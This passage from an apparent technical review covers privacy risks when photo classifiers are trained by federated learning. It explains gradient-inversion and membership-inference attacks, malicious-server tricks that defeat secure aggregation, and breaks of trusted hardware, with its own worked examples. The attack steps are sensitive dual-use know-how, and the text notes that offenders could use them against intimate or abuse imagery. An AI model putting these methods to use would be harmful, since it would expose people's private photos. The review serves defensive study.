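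They conclude that reconstruction is improbable for modern classifiers and detectors in their usual configurations, even from one photo at a time. That seems right for the attack they tested, but small changes to a network can make reconstruction possible. Both Swin models gave accurate reconstructions after the researchers adapted them to pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. In ResNet-18, an older network, moving the normalisation from after each convolution to before it allowed recognisable pictures to be reconstructed from batches of 16. A developer who shrinks a network to fit on cheap phones could easily make such a change without thinking about privacy. The researchers also used only one target photo in each setting, which is weak evidence for a product with millions of users.

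Valadi and colleagues leave out attackers with a learned prior, meaning a model of what the victim's photos tend to look like. They argue that a server in a privacy-sensitive project may not have one. That is plausible for medical scans but much less so for snapshots, since anyone can download millions of public photos and an image generator trained on them.

Such a prior can help an attack considerably. According to Valadi and colleagues, the earlier GradViT work used a second, pretrained network to help rebuild pictures of 224 by 224 pixels from vision transformers' gradients, and found these models more vulnerable than convolutional ones. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to clean up the noisy pictures that other attacks produce, which brought them up to 46% closer to the originals by the DreamSim measure. The paper shows examples from an update that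 covered 256 photos, though the network was VGG-16, an old design with large fully connected layers.

It is hard to tell how much of a cleaned-up picture comes from the update and how much from the prior. Valadi and colleagues tested an extreme case where the attacker started with the true photo plus added noise. With ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the final picture was only about as good as the starting point, so the gradient had supplied little. An attacker using a diffusion model against such a network might produce a convincing picture of a bedroom that isn't the owner's.

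### Why both results can be true

Valadi and colleagues recovered almost nothing from a model update computed on one photo, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi were able to reconstruct nearly everything when the update came from 128 photos. These results don't conflict, because the studies used different networks and attacks.

| | Valadi and colleagues | Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi |
|---|---|---|
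| First layer | Shares its weights across the picture | Fully connected, with ReLU |
| Attack | Search for a picture with a matching gradient | Division and subtraction |
| Weights | Trained, for the ImageNet classifiers | Random |
| Training step | One, usually with normalisation that depends on the photo | One, without normalisation |
| Photos per update | Usually 1 | 64 to 1,024 |
| Outcome | Mostly noise | 94% to 100% of ImageNet photos, up to 128 per update |

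How much an update reveals about the photos depends most on the model's first layer. If that layer is fully connected, each neuron has separate weights for every pixel, so the update can contain whole photos. A layer that reuses the same weights across the picture combines information from different parts of it before the phone sends the update. Developers rarely put a fully connected layer first in a photo model because it would be too large. With 1,000 neurons and color pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, it would have about 150 million weights, and every phone would have to upload about 600 megabytes per round.

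Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi refer to an "honestly trained network" in their abstract, but they tested untrained networks with random weights. Federated training can begin from such weights, so at least the first round would be exposed. Training changes which photos activate which neurons, so the attack could become stronger or weaker as training continues. The tests also used 64-bit numbers, while phones usually send 32-bit or smaller ones. At lower precision, rounding errors would build up with each subtraction and might stop the process early.

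Both studies looked at a single training step, but in federated averaging each phone takes many. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks and defences, points out that the extra steps help protect privacy, because the server has the model only from before and after the phone's training, not from the stages in between.

The formulas suggest that the help is limited, though neither study tested this. If only one photo in the album ever activates a certain neuron, each plain gradient step adds some multiple of $x$ to the neuron's weights and adds the multiplier itself to its bias. The total change in the weights divided by the total change in the bias is therefore still $x$. The subtraction becomes difficult, however, because a photo's exact contribution depends on intermediate weights that the server never receives. So a server might still recover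 a few unusual photos from an album but not the rest.

In both studies, the server received each phone's update separately and without added noise. Secure aggregation can hide the individual updates, and noise can obscure them, though Ren and Zhang note that noise also makes the model harder to train.

### A small trainable head on a frozen encoder

A public encoder with fixed weights and a small trainable part on top, called the head, seems to be the best design for phones. Neither study tested this design, so what follows is an inference from the mathematics.

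The head receives only the photo's embedding $e$. If the head begins with a fully connected ReLU layer, a neuron that only one photo activates has weight gradient $c\,e$ and bias gradient $c$, and their ratio is $e$. **The closed-form attack would therefore return embeddings, not pixels.** *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for attacks on the last layers of ordinary classifiers. Those attacks recover the network's internal representation of a photo, and the attacker then needs a decoder to turn it into a picture.

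The phone computes the head's update using only embeddings and labels, so no attack on that update can reveal more about the photos than the embeddings and labels do. This holds even if the server is malicious, as long as the phone uses its own copy of the encoder and doesn't let the server replace it.

It is a real gain, but decoders and matching programs can still recover much of what a photo shows from its embedding. In the case of the woman in the mirror, the server might learn that the photo shows a partly dressed person in a bedroom, but not be able to see her face.

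The number of photos an update could expose also depends on the size of the head, because each neuron can reveal at most one photo's embedding. A layer with 1,000 neurons could therefore expose many more photos than a layer with ten. The smallest possible head is the weighted sum in PrivLEX, which has a single output and no ReLU. Every photo affects that output, so an update from 40 photos would give the server one mixture of 40 embeddings and no obvious way to separate them.

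Even this head's updates reveal something about the photos' labels. The bias gradient is the average of $\hat p - y$, the predicted probability minus the label. If all the weights start at zero, $\hat p$ is 0.5 for every photo in the first training step. A phone where 12 of the 40 photos are private would then send a bias gradient of 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and the server could work out that exactly 30% of them are private. If the update comes from only one photo, the gradient's sign reveals that photo's label. Most people would probably mind this less than a leaked picture, but it is still information about their private photos that they didn't agree to share.

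### Servers that tamper with the model

The attacks so far assume that the server is honest and sends out the intended model. A malicious server can choose the weights so that more photos each activate a neuron that no other photo in the batch activates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi did this mainly by changing the biases in the first layer. When they calibrated the biases on a batch of sample photos, the attack recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred photos on many of their datasets, where the version with an honest server had mostly failed.

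Tampering also weakens the protection that comes from a network's design. Some early attacks added layers near the input, where they could read pixels directly. Others keep the design but alter the weights so that one photo dominates the gradient of a whole batch. In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe their earlier attack, which recovered up to 1,024 ImageNet photos from a single batch but needed ten rounds with the same client. Their new attack also lets the attacker prove which reconstructions are correct. This matters most for tables of numbers, where a person can't spot a wrong record by looking.

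The most worrying variant for private albums is Geminio, which Carletti and colleagues analyse in their paper on detection. The attacker describes the wanted photos in ordinary words, such as "human faces", and uses a vision-language model to help train weights that make matching photos stand out in the update. Whoever runs the server could presumably describe nudity or passports, and so use the training of a screening model to find the photos it should protect.

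Clients can defend themselves because a tampered model tends to have unusual weights or perform unusually. Carletti and colleagues examined four recent attacks, most of which their designers had presented as hard to notice. Two set weights by hand, leaving whole layers of neurons that are copies or multiples of one another, which practically never happens in real training. The other two, including Geminio, learn their weights and leave no such pattern, but the altered model suddenly does badly on the client's own data. A client can notice this by comparing its losses with those from the last model it trained. Carletti and colleagues report that these checks detect the attacks effectively and need no change to the training protocol.

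In *Hear No Evil*, Wang and Li (2025) argue that attacks by malicious servers are inherently limited in practice and that basic monitoring would often expose them. They propose a simple check that a client can run before training, but doubt that realistic systems strictly need one.

This is probably too optimistic for phones. A hospital takes part in every round and can compare each new model with the last, but a phone may be called on only once and then has no earlier model to compare. The attack that mainly changes biases could also be difficult to spot in the first round. It can leave the weights as random as those of any new model, so in theory it would pass the checks for copied neurons. Checking for a drop in accuracy wouldn't help either, because a new model isn't accurate yet. Carletti and colleagues did not test this attack, which appeared after they published.

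A check inside the app helps protect against an intruder or a rogue employee who controls only the server. In most products, though, one company writes both the server software and the app, so the check gives no protection from that company, which could remove it in the next update. Protection from the company would require somebody else to control the code on the phone, perhaps the maker of the operating system, or outsiders to inspect it.

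### How a legal finding affected a Swedish hospital project

Uncertainty about what model updates reveal has already affected a real project, though it used patient records rather than photos. Two Swedish healthcare providers, Region Halland and Sahlgrenska University Hospital, wanted to train a model together to predict which heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The Swedish privacy authority, IMY, began advising them on the law in autumn 2022. AI Sweden's *Regulatory Pilot Testbed* describes this advisory work as a trial of a new way for innovators and the regulator to work together.

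IMY's *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (2023) found that each healthcare provider appeared to have a legal basis for training on its own patients' data, but that sharing the resulting weights could count as disclosing personal data. IMY concluded that the weights might retain information about patients, so that one provider could extract the other's data from the joint model. Swedish law generally keeps patient data secret, and IMY did not examine whether any exception applied.

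The providers thought that an attack would take specialist knowledge, bad intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might still fail. They had also set up the system without real patient data. Neither point changed the conclusion, because IMY asked whether such access could be ruled out, so showing that reconstruction is improbable would not be enough. IMY stressed that its finding applied to this set-up and not to all federated learning.

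As a result, the project was not extended, according to Valadi and colleagues, who see this as a warning about the consequences of exaggerated fears. They say that official attitudes in Sweden have since become more favourable, as long as a project's specific risks are assessed. They cite *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (2026), the report of a government inquiry into privacy-enhancing technology in public administration.

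Valadi and colleagues describe IMY's concern as gradient inversion by another participant. In its report, IMY instead names membership inference and model inversion, which a provider would carry out on the joint model. Gradient inversion is also possible when there are only two participants, because each provider knows its own weights and receives the average of both. If both sets of weights count equally, a provider can double the average and subtract its own weights to get the other's exactly, which puts it in the same position as the server. Two police forces that trained a joint CSAM detector this way could do the same to each other.

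## Hiding each update from the server: secure aggregation, protected hardware and encryption

The attacks on model updates depend on the server seeing each phone's update, but the server needs only the total to improve the shared model. With secure aggregation, each phone adds a random mask to its update, and the masks cancel out in the total. Phones can also send their updates to a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read, or encrypt them in a way that still lets a computer calculate with them.

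### Masks that cancel out

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes an influential version of secure aggregation designed at Google. Suppose phones A, B and C hold the numbers 5, 2 and 9, and the server should learn only the total. Each pair of phones shares a random mask: 4 for A and B, 7 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. One phone adds the mask to its number and the other subtracts it.

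| Phone | Its number | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 4 + 7 | 16 |
| B | 2 | − 4 + 1 | −1 |
| C | 9 | − 7 − 1 | 1 |

The three messages add up to 16, and so do the original numbers. (A also sends 16, but that is a coincidence.)

In ordinary arithmetic, a very large message would still suggest that the number it hides is large. The phones therefore convert their updates to whole numbers in a fixed range and use arithmetic that wraps round, as on a clock. If it wraps round at 100, B sends 99 instead of −1, and the total of 116 becomes 16. When the phones pick each mask uniformly at random from 0 to 99, every message is equally likely, whatever number it hides.

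A real update contains millions of numbers, and each needs its own mask. To avoid sending each other millions of masks, two phones exchange short public keys through the server. Each phone combines its own secret key with the other's public key, and both get the same result, which the server can't compute from the public keys alone. The phones then feed that result into the same random-number generator and get identical lists of masks.

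With 1,024 phones and about a million 16-bit numbers per update, masking makes each phone send 1.73 times as much data, mostly because the total of 1,024 numbers needs more digits than any one of them. By Bonawitz and colleagues' formula, an update for FLAIR's network of 11 million weights would take about 36 megabytes in a round of 1,000 phones. An unprotected update at the usual precision takes 45 megabytes. The masked update is smaller because the phones round each number to 16 bits.

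### When a phone drops out

Suppose C loses its connection after A and B have sent their messages. The server has 16 and −1, which add up to 15, but A and B hold only 7 between them. The extra 8 comes from the masks they share with C.

To prepare for this, each phone splits its secret key into shares at the start of the round and gives one to every other phone. Anyone with enough of the shares can rebuild the key, but fewer shares give no information about it. The server collects the shares of C's key from the remaining phones, rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 7 and 1, and subtracts them.

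But C's message may only have been late. If it now arrives, the server can remove the known masks from the 1 that C sent and recover C's number, 9. A dishonest server could do the same by falsely claiming that C had dropped out. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each phone add another mask of its own and split that mask into shares too. If C's own mask is 20, C sends 21 instead of 1. The server can ask the other phones for shares of C's key or shares of C's own mask, but an honest phone never gives out both. If the server declares C gone and then receives C's message, it can work out only that C's number plus an unknown mask makes 29.

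This protection requires enough honest phones. If the server follows the protocol, rebuilding a secret must require shares from more than half of the phones. The threshold rises to two thirds if the server may misreport which phones dropped out, and to four fifths if it can also read some phones' memory.

The server also passes on the public keys, so it could substitute its own keys and impersonate phones to one another. Bonawitz and colleagues tolerate this risk partly because the code for that stage is small enough for outsiders to audit. Later designs often assume an independent directory of keys instead. Apart from key distribution, much the same scheme is still in use. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies it to recordings of brain activity, with each client sharing masks only with its neighbours in a network.

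### When the total gives a photo away

With secure aggregation, the server sees only the phones' combined update, which resembles an update from one phone with many photos. If ten phones each compute a plain gradient on ten photos, their combined gradient is the same as one phone's gradient on all 100, so an attack that works on a batch of 100 also works on the total. For example, in a fully connected first layer, the server can still recover a photo by dividing a neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient if no other photo on any phone in the round activates that neuron.

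*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues, 2025) explains that secure aggregation fails to hide a value when only one phone has a non-zero value at that position in its update, because the total there is then that phone's value. A malicious server can alter the model to make this happen.

The server doesn't automatically learn which phone the value came from. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents an attack and suggests that a malicious server could use it to recover all the data behind the totals over enough rounds, but not necessarily to link the data to particular clients. This anonymity gives some protection to typed words but much less to photos, because a face or the name on a prescription identifies the person anyway.

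Suimon and colleagues' defence reveals the total at a position only if at least $t$ phones contributed to it. Each phone adds extra masks at the positions where its update isn't zero, and shares them with a small group of helper phones. The server reports how many phones contributed at each position, and the helpers release the masks only where the count is at least $t$. If the server lies about the count, the masks it receives don't match those in the total, and the result is useless. The server still learns which positions each phone contributed to, which the researchers consider a minor risk.

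They report little effect on the model's performance. A screening model's performance might suffer more, because the positions with few contributors may be the ones that respond to rare content. If only one phone in a round has a photo of an injury, this defence could hide much of what the model would have learned from it.

The total can also reveal labels. With the small trainable head described earlier, secure aggregation is meant to show the server only the share of private photos across the whole round, not the share on any one phone. But *Breaking Secure Aggregation* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that infers individual clients' labels from aggregated gradients alone.

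### Fake phones and mismatched models

A dishonest server can get around the masks without breaking any cryptography. In the example with three phones, if B and C are fakes that the server controls, it already knows their values, 2 and 9. It subtracts them from the total of 16 and learns that A holds 5.

In *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023) used this approach to reconstruct pictures even when each phone was supposed to add a little random noise. The noise was meant to build up across many phones, but the fake devices added none, leaving only the noise from the victim's phone. The attack needs hundreds of fake devices and a server that chooses who takes part, which is realistic for a large company. Boenisch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Google researchers added 189 devices of their own to the training of the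 company's keyboard app. They also suggest that a few colluding employees could carry out the attack, since a change to a company's code often needs approval from only two or three people.

The server may not need to control all the other phones. *Lotto* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) explains how it can exploit the rule about dropouts. Suppose a round has 100 phones, 20 of them fake, and 60 shares are enough to rebuild a secret. The server tells half of the 80 honest phones that the victim has dropped out and the other half that it hasn't. The first half sends 40 shares of the victim's key, and the second half sends 40 shares of the victim's own mask. The fake phones supply the missing 20 shares of each, so the server can remove every mask from the victim's update.

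Lotto is a defence that takes the choice of participants away from the server. Each phone draws a random number that others can check, and the number decides whether the phone joins the round. This keeps the share of dishonest phones in a round close to their share of all registered phones, and lengthens each round by less than 10%. Without such a rule, a server could fill a round of a few hundred phones with dishonest ones, even if 99% of the 100,000 registered phones were honest. But Lotto doesn't limit how many fake phones a company can register, so they could still outnumber the real ones unless someone independent checks the registrations.

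The server can also isolate one phone's update even when every phone is honest. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, did this by sending the targeted phone the normal model and every other phone a model altered so that its gradient is always zero. The total then equals the targeted phone's update, however many phones take part.

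A phone can detect possible tampering if its entire gradient is zero. A subtler version of the attack manipulates the gradients of only a few weights, perhaps two out of millions. The server alters the other phones' models so that their gradients for those weights are always zero, and trains the victim's model to produce nonzero gradients there only if a particular photo is in the batch. In tests on small pictures, this never missed the target photo and was about 99% accurate overall with batches of up to 128. The false alarms came from similar-looking pictures. Someone who already has a copy of an intimate photo could use this attack to find out whether a particular phone also holds it.

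Pasquini and colleagues propose that the phones sign and compare the models they received, or compute their masks partly from the model. The second method needs no extra round of messages, and the masks cancel only if everyone has the same model. Neither defence helps if the server sends the same altered model to everyone, and neither suits personalised systems, which give people different models on purpose.

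Secure aggregation adds little overhead and is effective against a server that follows the protocol, or an intruder who can only read what the server receives. It offers much less protection from a company that runs the server and also decides which phones take part and what they train. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people who don't trust the server should not take part, or should add enough noise to their updates on their own phones that their protection doesn't depend on anyone else.

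### A chip that proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. Even an administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change them. *ExclaveFL* (2024) describes several kinds. Intel's SGX protects part of a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a shared server. Nvidia's H100 extends the protection to graphics processors, which developers usually use to train image models.

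The phone has to know what program is inside before it sends anything. The process that tells it, remote attestation, works like this:

1. The company publishes the program's code and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. When the server loads the program, the processor computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs it with a key that comes from a secret inside the chip.
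3. The phone checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the hash with the published one.
4. If both are right, the phone encrypts its data so that only the program inside the chip can decrypt them, and sends them.

According to *Sharing without Showing* (2024), users can compile the published code themselves to confirm that it matches what the chip is running. Few people would do this, so most would depend on outside experts to read the code. A matching hash shows which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. The app that makes the comparison may also come from the company the user is trying to check.

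*PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a system from Meta that collects statistics from phones in this way. Each phone gets its proof before it sends any data. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) applies protected hardware to training and has some clients audit the process. The program inside the chip picks these auditors at random from candidates the server proposes. This makes it harder for the server to install its own auditors, although some could still be dishonest.

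Protected hardware can do more than add up model updates. In the federated privacy adviser, a program inside a protected chip could sort people's models into clusters without revealing the models to the company. Phones could also upload their photos for ordinary central training inside the chip, which should help with the rare content that federated training handles badly. But a break-in would then expose the photos themselves instead of model updates.

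### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

*TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks on protected hardware from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a small device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both work because current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way. In TEE.fail, the attacker watches the encrypted traffic for repetitions and works out secrets from them. In Battering RAM, the attacker makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory and uses the overlap to extract secrets. Fixing this flaw in the encryption requires new hardware.

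The attacker has to open the machine, so a guarded data centre offers some protection. Guards help less if a photo company runs the program on its own servers, because the people with physical access work for the party that isn't supposed to see the photos. Renting machines from a separate cloud provider is safer, since the company would need the provider's help to open one.

Other attacks need only software. AMD's chips sign attestation reports with a key that depends on the firmware version, so that a machine with old, insecure firmware can't be passed off as up to date. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, broke this protection on AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of server chips with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw in how the chip's built-in boot code decrypts firmware to run their own code on its security processor, and then extracted the secret that the chip uses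 to derive all its signing keys. With that secret, an attacker can forge valid reports for any firmware version.

A forged report could convince a phone that it was talking to the published program when it was sending its photos to an ordinary server. This is worse than a leak from one machine, because an attacker might need only one compromised chip to deceive every phone that accepts chips of that generation. The phones could refuse to trust Milan chips, but only if someone updates their list of accepted chips.

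*Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites several more attacks from 2025, including WireTap on Intel's SGX, Heracles on AMD's SEV-SNP and TDXploit on Intel's TDX. Protected hardware still looks useful as an extra barrier against intruders and curious staff, but so many recent attacks make it risky as the only protection for a store of intimate photos.

### Calculating with encrypted photos

Homomorphic encryption encrypts numbers so that a computer can add and multiply them without decrypting them. Unlike protected hardware, it doesn't rely on a chip to keep the data secret. Given encrypted versions of 5 and 2, a server can add them to get an encrypted 7 or multiply them to get an encrypted 10. It can't read any of the four numbers, because only the owner of the secret key can decrypt them.

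A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, which the server can do on encrypted numbers. Other steps need replacements. ReLU, for example, requires checking whether a number is positive, and the server can't do that when the number is encrypted. *ReBoot* (2025), a method for training small networks on encrypted data, uses $z^2 + z$ instead. The server also has to run a slow refresh after a limited number of multiplications in a row. ReBoot needs fewer refreshes because it splits the network into blocks that learn separately, which keeps the chains of multiplications short.

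In *HETAL* (2024), the owner of the photos runs a fixed public encoder on them, encrypts only the resulting embeddings and sends these to a server, which trains a classifier on them. This solves the main problem with sharing embeddings, because a server that can't read them can't turn them back into pictures. On hardware that included one graphics processor, a multiplication took 1.6 milliseconds and a refresh took 159 milliseconds, but each operation handles up to 32,768 numbers at once.

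*GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) trained a whole network on encrypted pictures, also with one graphics processor. The table compares these results with those of the same models trained without encryption.

| Trained part | Pictures | Time when encrypted | Accuracy, encrypted | Accuracy, unencrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
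| Last layer (HETAL) | CIFAR-10 | 52 minutes | 96.57% | 96.62% |
| Last layer (HETAL) | People with and without face masks | 9 minutes | 95.46% | 95.46% |
| Last layer (HETAL) | Skin conditions | 19 minutes | 76.06% | 76.01% |
| Whole small network (Mihara) | 4,800 handwritten digits | 49 minutes | 90.35% | 90.41% |

Encryption barely affects accuracy. The time it adds is tolerable for training a last layer, but not for training a whole network. Mihara's network has fewer than 7,000 weights and reads pictures of 196 pixels, and an ordinary laptop could train it unencrypted in seconds. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 768 times as many numbers as one of those pictures. Still, running the refreshes and other encrypted arithmetic on the graphics processor made Mihara's training almost 49 times as fast as his CPU version.

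In these systems, one party owns all the data and holds the key. That might suit a hotline that wants to rent computing power without showing its images to a cloud company. But custodians can usually train such small classifiers on their own computers, so they may have little reason to rent any. If the photos came from millions of phones, whoever held the key could decrypt everyone's contributions.

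### Splitting the work between servers

Multi-party computation avoids having one key holder by splitting each number between servers that belong to different organisations. Suppose again that the arithmetic wraps round at 100. A phone can split its 5 into 61 and 44, which add up to 105, and send one part to each of two servers. Each part on its own is a random number. Another phone splits its 2 into 30 and 72. One server adds 61 and 30 to get 91, and the other adds 44 and 72 to get 116, which wraps round to 16. The two results add up to 107, or 7, the correct total.

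Secure aggregation is a form of multi-party computation, and it is efficient because it only requires addition. Servers can add without exchanging messages, but they have to exchange messages to multiply, and training a network takes an enormous number of multiplications.

The network connection can therefore matter as much as the computers. In *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026), three servers trained a model on cell measurements in about 20 minutes over a connection of 5 gigabits per second, and in 45 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The data owners could go offline after sending their shares, which would be convenient for phones.

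Image models need more computation. *CryptGPU* (2021) reported that private training took roughly 2,000 times as long as ordinary training on a graphics processor. At that rate, a model that normally trains in an hour would take 83 days. Newer systems may have reduced the gap.

This protects the photos only if the servers' operators don't combine their parts. A photo company that ran every server could combine them itself, so it would need partners to run some of the servers, and its users would have to trust those partners to refuse to combine the parts.

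### Why checking a photo is easier than learning from it

Encrypted computation is more common for checking photos with a finished model than for training one. The server runs the model once to check a photo. Training requires running it forwards and backwards over thousands of photos, usually several times.

Each training step is also harder than checking a photo. When a server checks an encrypted photo, it can leave its own weights unencrypted, and multiplying an encrypted number by an unencrypted one takes less computation than multiplying two encrypted numbers. After the first training update, the weights depend on the private photos, so they have to be encrypted too. The developer also can't see how accurate the model is becoming without asking the key holder to decrypt something. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) calls the encrypted training of deep networks "largely underexplored",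 and its own measurements cover only the checking of pictures.

Even checking a photo takes a lot of computation and data transfer if the whole model runs under encryption. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) reports 2.8 seconds and 420 mebibytes of traffic for one photo with SqueezeNet, a small network. At that rate, a million photos would require about 440 terabytes of traffic. *PRICE* (2026) saves work by encrypting only the last stage, which classifies a photo's embedding.

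Encrypted checking would be pointless for most screening, because a phone can run a network as small as SqueezeNet without sending anything. It makes more sense when the developer also wants to keep the weights secret, as OpenAI does with its CSAM classifier. In principle, OpenAI could then screen a website's uploads without seeing them, although its classifier is probably much larger than SqueezeNet and would take more computation to run this way.

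### What the finished model can still give away

Secure aggregation, protected hardware and encryption can hide photos while a model learns from them, but they don't limit what the model memorises. Mihara notes that his method doesn't stop someone from extracting information from the model after its rightful owner decrypts it. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) makes the same point about secure aggregation, and tests whether the released results reveal whose data went into them. Even if nobody could read the mirror photo during training, the finished model might contain traces of it, and anyone with a copy of the model could look for them.

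## What the finished model reveals about its training photos

An attacker doesn't always need a copy of the finished model. Some attacks work by sending it pictures and reading its answers.

### Testing for one photo

Models tend to be more confident about photos they trained on than about new ones, and membership inference uses this difference to guess whether a photo was in the training set. Early attacks applied the same confidence threshold to every photo, according to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). This works badly because some photos are easy to classify. A sharp picture of a passport may score 0.98 on any decent document detector, even one that never trained on it.

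*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) introduced a stronger method, the likelihood-ratio attack, which works out what score to expect for each photo:

1. The attacker gathers data similar to the target's training set and trains many comparison models, half of them with the photo in question and half without it.
2. The attacker records the confidence $p$ that each comparison model gives the photo's correct label, and converts it to $\phi = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
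3. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the photo and another to the rest.
4. The attacker gets the target model's score for the photo and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal N(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal N(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of each group of scores. Say the models trained with the photo score about 4 on average and those trained without it about 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The target model gives the photo a confidence of 0.98, so $\phi$ is about 3.9, which is six times as likely under the first curve as under the second. The attacker declares the photo a member if this ratio is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but misses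 more members.

Training new comparison models for every photo takes a lot of computation. The "offline" version that *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) describes uses only models trained without the photo and checks whether the target's score is unusually high for such a model. The attacker can then reuse the same models for many photos. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) presents another attack that needs less computation, which compares the photo with many other photos. All of these attacks need data like the target's. Such data is easy to get for an adviser trained on Flickr photos. For a CSAM detector, the attacker would need a large collection of CSAM, which some offenders have.

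The attacker also needs a copy of the photo, or something close to it, so the attack mostly reveals where the picture has been. If an acquaintance of the woman in the mirror had a copy cropped to her face, and a nudity detector responded to it as it does to its training photos, the acquaintance could infer that an intimate original exists. If a CSAM detector responded to an ordinary-looking portrait of a child as it does to its training images, that would identify the child as a victim. Offenders could also test their own files to learn which ones the police have seized.

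### How much a hit proves

An attacker might have 10,000 candidate photos, 100 of which were in the training set. Suppose the attack flags 10% of the training photos and 0.1% of the others. It therefore flags 10 photos correctly and about 10 wrongly, so about half of the flagged photos were in the training set. Yet its balanced accuracy is only 55%, which looks barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

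A different attack could also reach 55% by flagging 55% of the members and 45% of everything else. It would flag 55 members and 4,455 non-members, so its results would be of little use. Researchers now usually report how many members an attack finds at a very low false positive rate for this reason.

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) measured the likelihood-ratio attack this way, using 256 comparison models. They suspected that earlier tests had exaggerated the danger by attacking overfitted models, which fit their training examples much more closely than new ones. The loss ratio in the table measures overfitting by dividing the average loss on new images by the average loss on training images. "Regularised" models had stronger safeguards against overfitting, such as random changes to the training images.

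| Images | Training | Loss ratio | Accuracy on new images | Members found at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 71.0 | 93.6% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised | 1.9 | 94.1% | 2.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Regularised and pretrained | 1.4 | 97.0% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 10.2 | 69.3% | 15.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised | 1.5 | 68.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Regularised and pretrained | 1.8 | 83.6% | 2.4% |
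| Traffic signs | Conventional | 1.4 | 98.7% | 0.3% |
| Traffic signs | Regularised and pretrained | 1.0 | 98.9% | 0.1% |

The attacker with 10,000 candidates had roughly the success rate shown in the first row. Against the third model, the same attacker would find 0.5 members on average and make about 10 false accusations, so only about one accusation in 20 would be right. Protection did not reduce accuracy here, because the pretrained models were also the most accurate. A developer can compute the loss ratio without running an attack, so it is an easy warning sign to check.

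Even these figures overstate what the attacker could achieve, because the attacker set the threshold using the target's own training data. When Jebreel and colleagues set the threshold using the comparison models instead, precision fell. They aimed for one false positive in 100,000 and assumed that 1% of candidates were members. Against the regularised CIFAR-10 model, 67% of the photos the attack flagged were members on average, though this varied greatly between target models. Retraining a model also changed which photos the attack flagged at such strict thresholds.

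So a single hit against a well-trained model is poor evidence, but it could still do harm. A blackmailer needs only a few promising leads, and Jebreel and colleagues acknowledge that uncertain hits can single people out for further investigation.

### Rare photos, small groups and duplicates

The averages also hide differences between photos. If a training set contains thousands of similar beach pictures, leaving one out hardly changes the model, so the two bell curves almost completely overlap. But the model's answer for the only picture of a rare skin condition may depend heavily on whether it trained on that picture, in which case the curves are far apart and the test is easy. The unusual photos that a screening model most needs are therefore likely to be the most exposed.

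The same thing happens to groups of people when a system trains a separate model for each group. Jung, Biswas and Palamidessi (2025), in *Mitigating Membership Inference Vulnerability in Personalized Federated Learning*, simulated 200 participants with handwritten digits and trained separate models for a majority and a minority. When the minority made up 10% of participants, the membership inference attack's balanced accuracy was 81% for the minority and 51.5% for the majority. The minority's figure was 63% when it made up 30% of participants and 52% when the two groups were equal in size.

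The federated privacy adviser also sorts people into clusters, so people with unusual attitudes to privacy might end up in a small cluster whose model reveals more about their photos. Jung and colleagues propose that the server itself attack every cluster's model and tell participants the results, so that a cautious person can choose a safer model that fits them less well. This doesn't make any of the models safer, and it relies on the server to report the risk honestly.

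Duplicates should raise the risk too, because the model trains on a photo ten times per pass if the training set contains ten copies. People often take several nearly identical pictures in a row, and a custodian may have seized the same abuse image from many offenders. Perceptual hashes can find most such copies before training starts.

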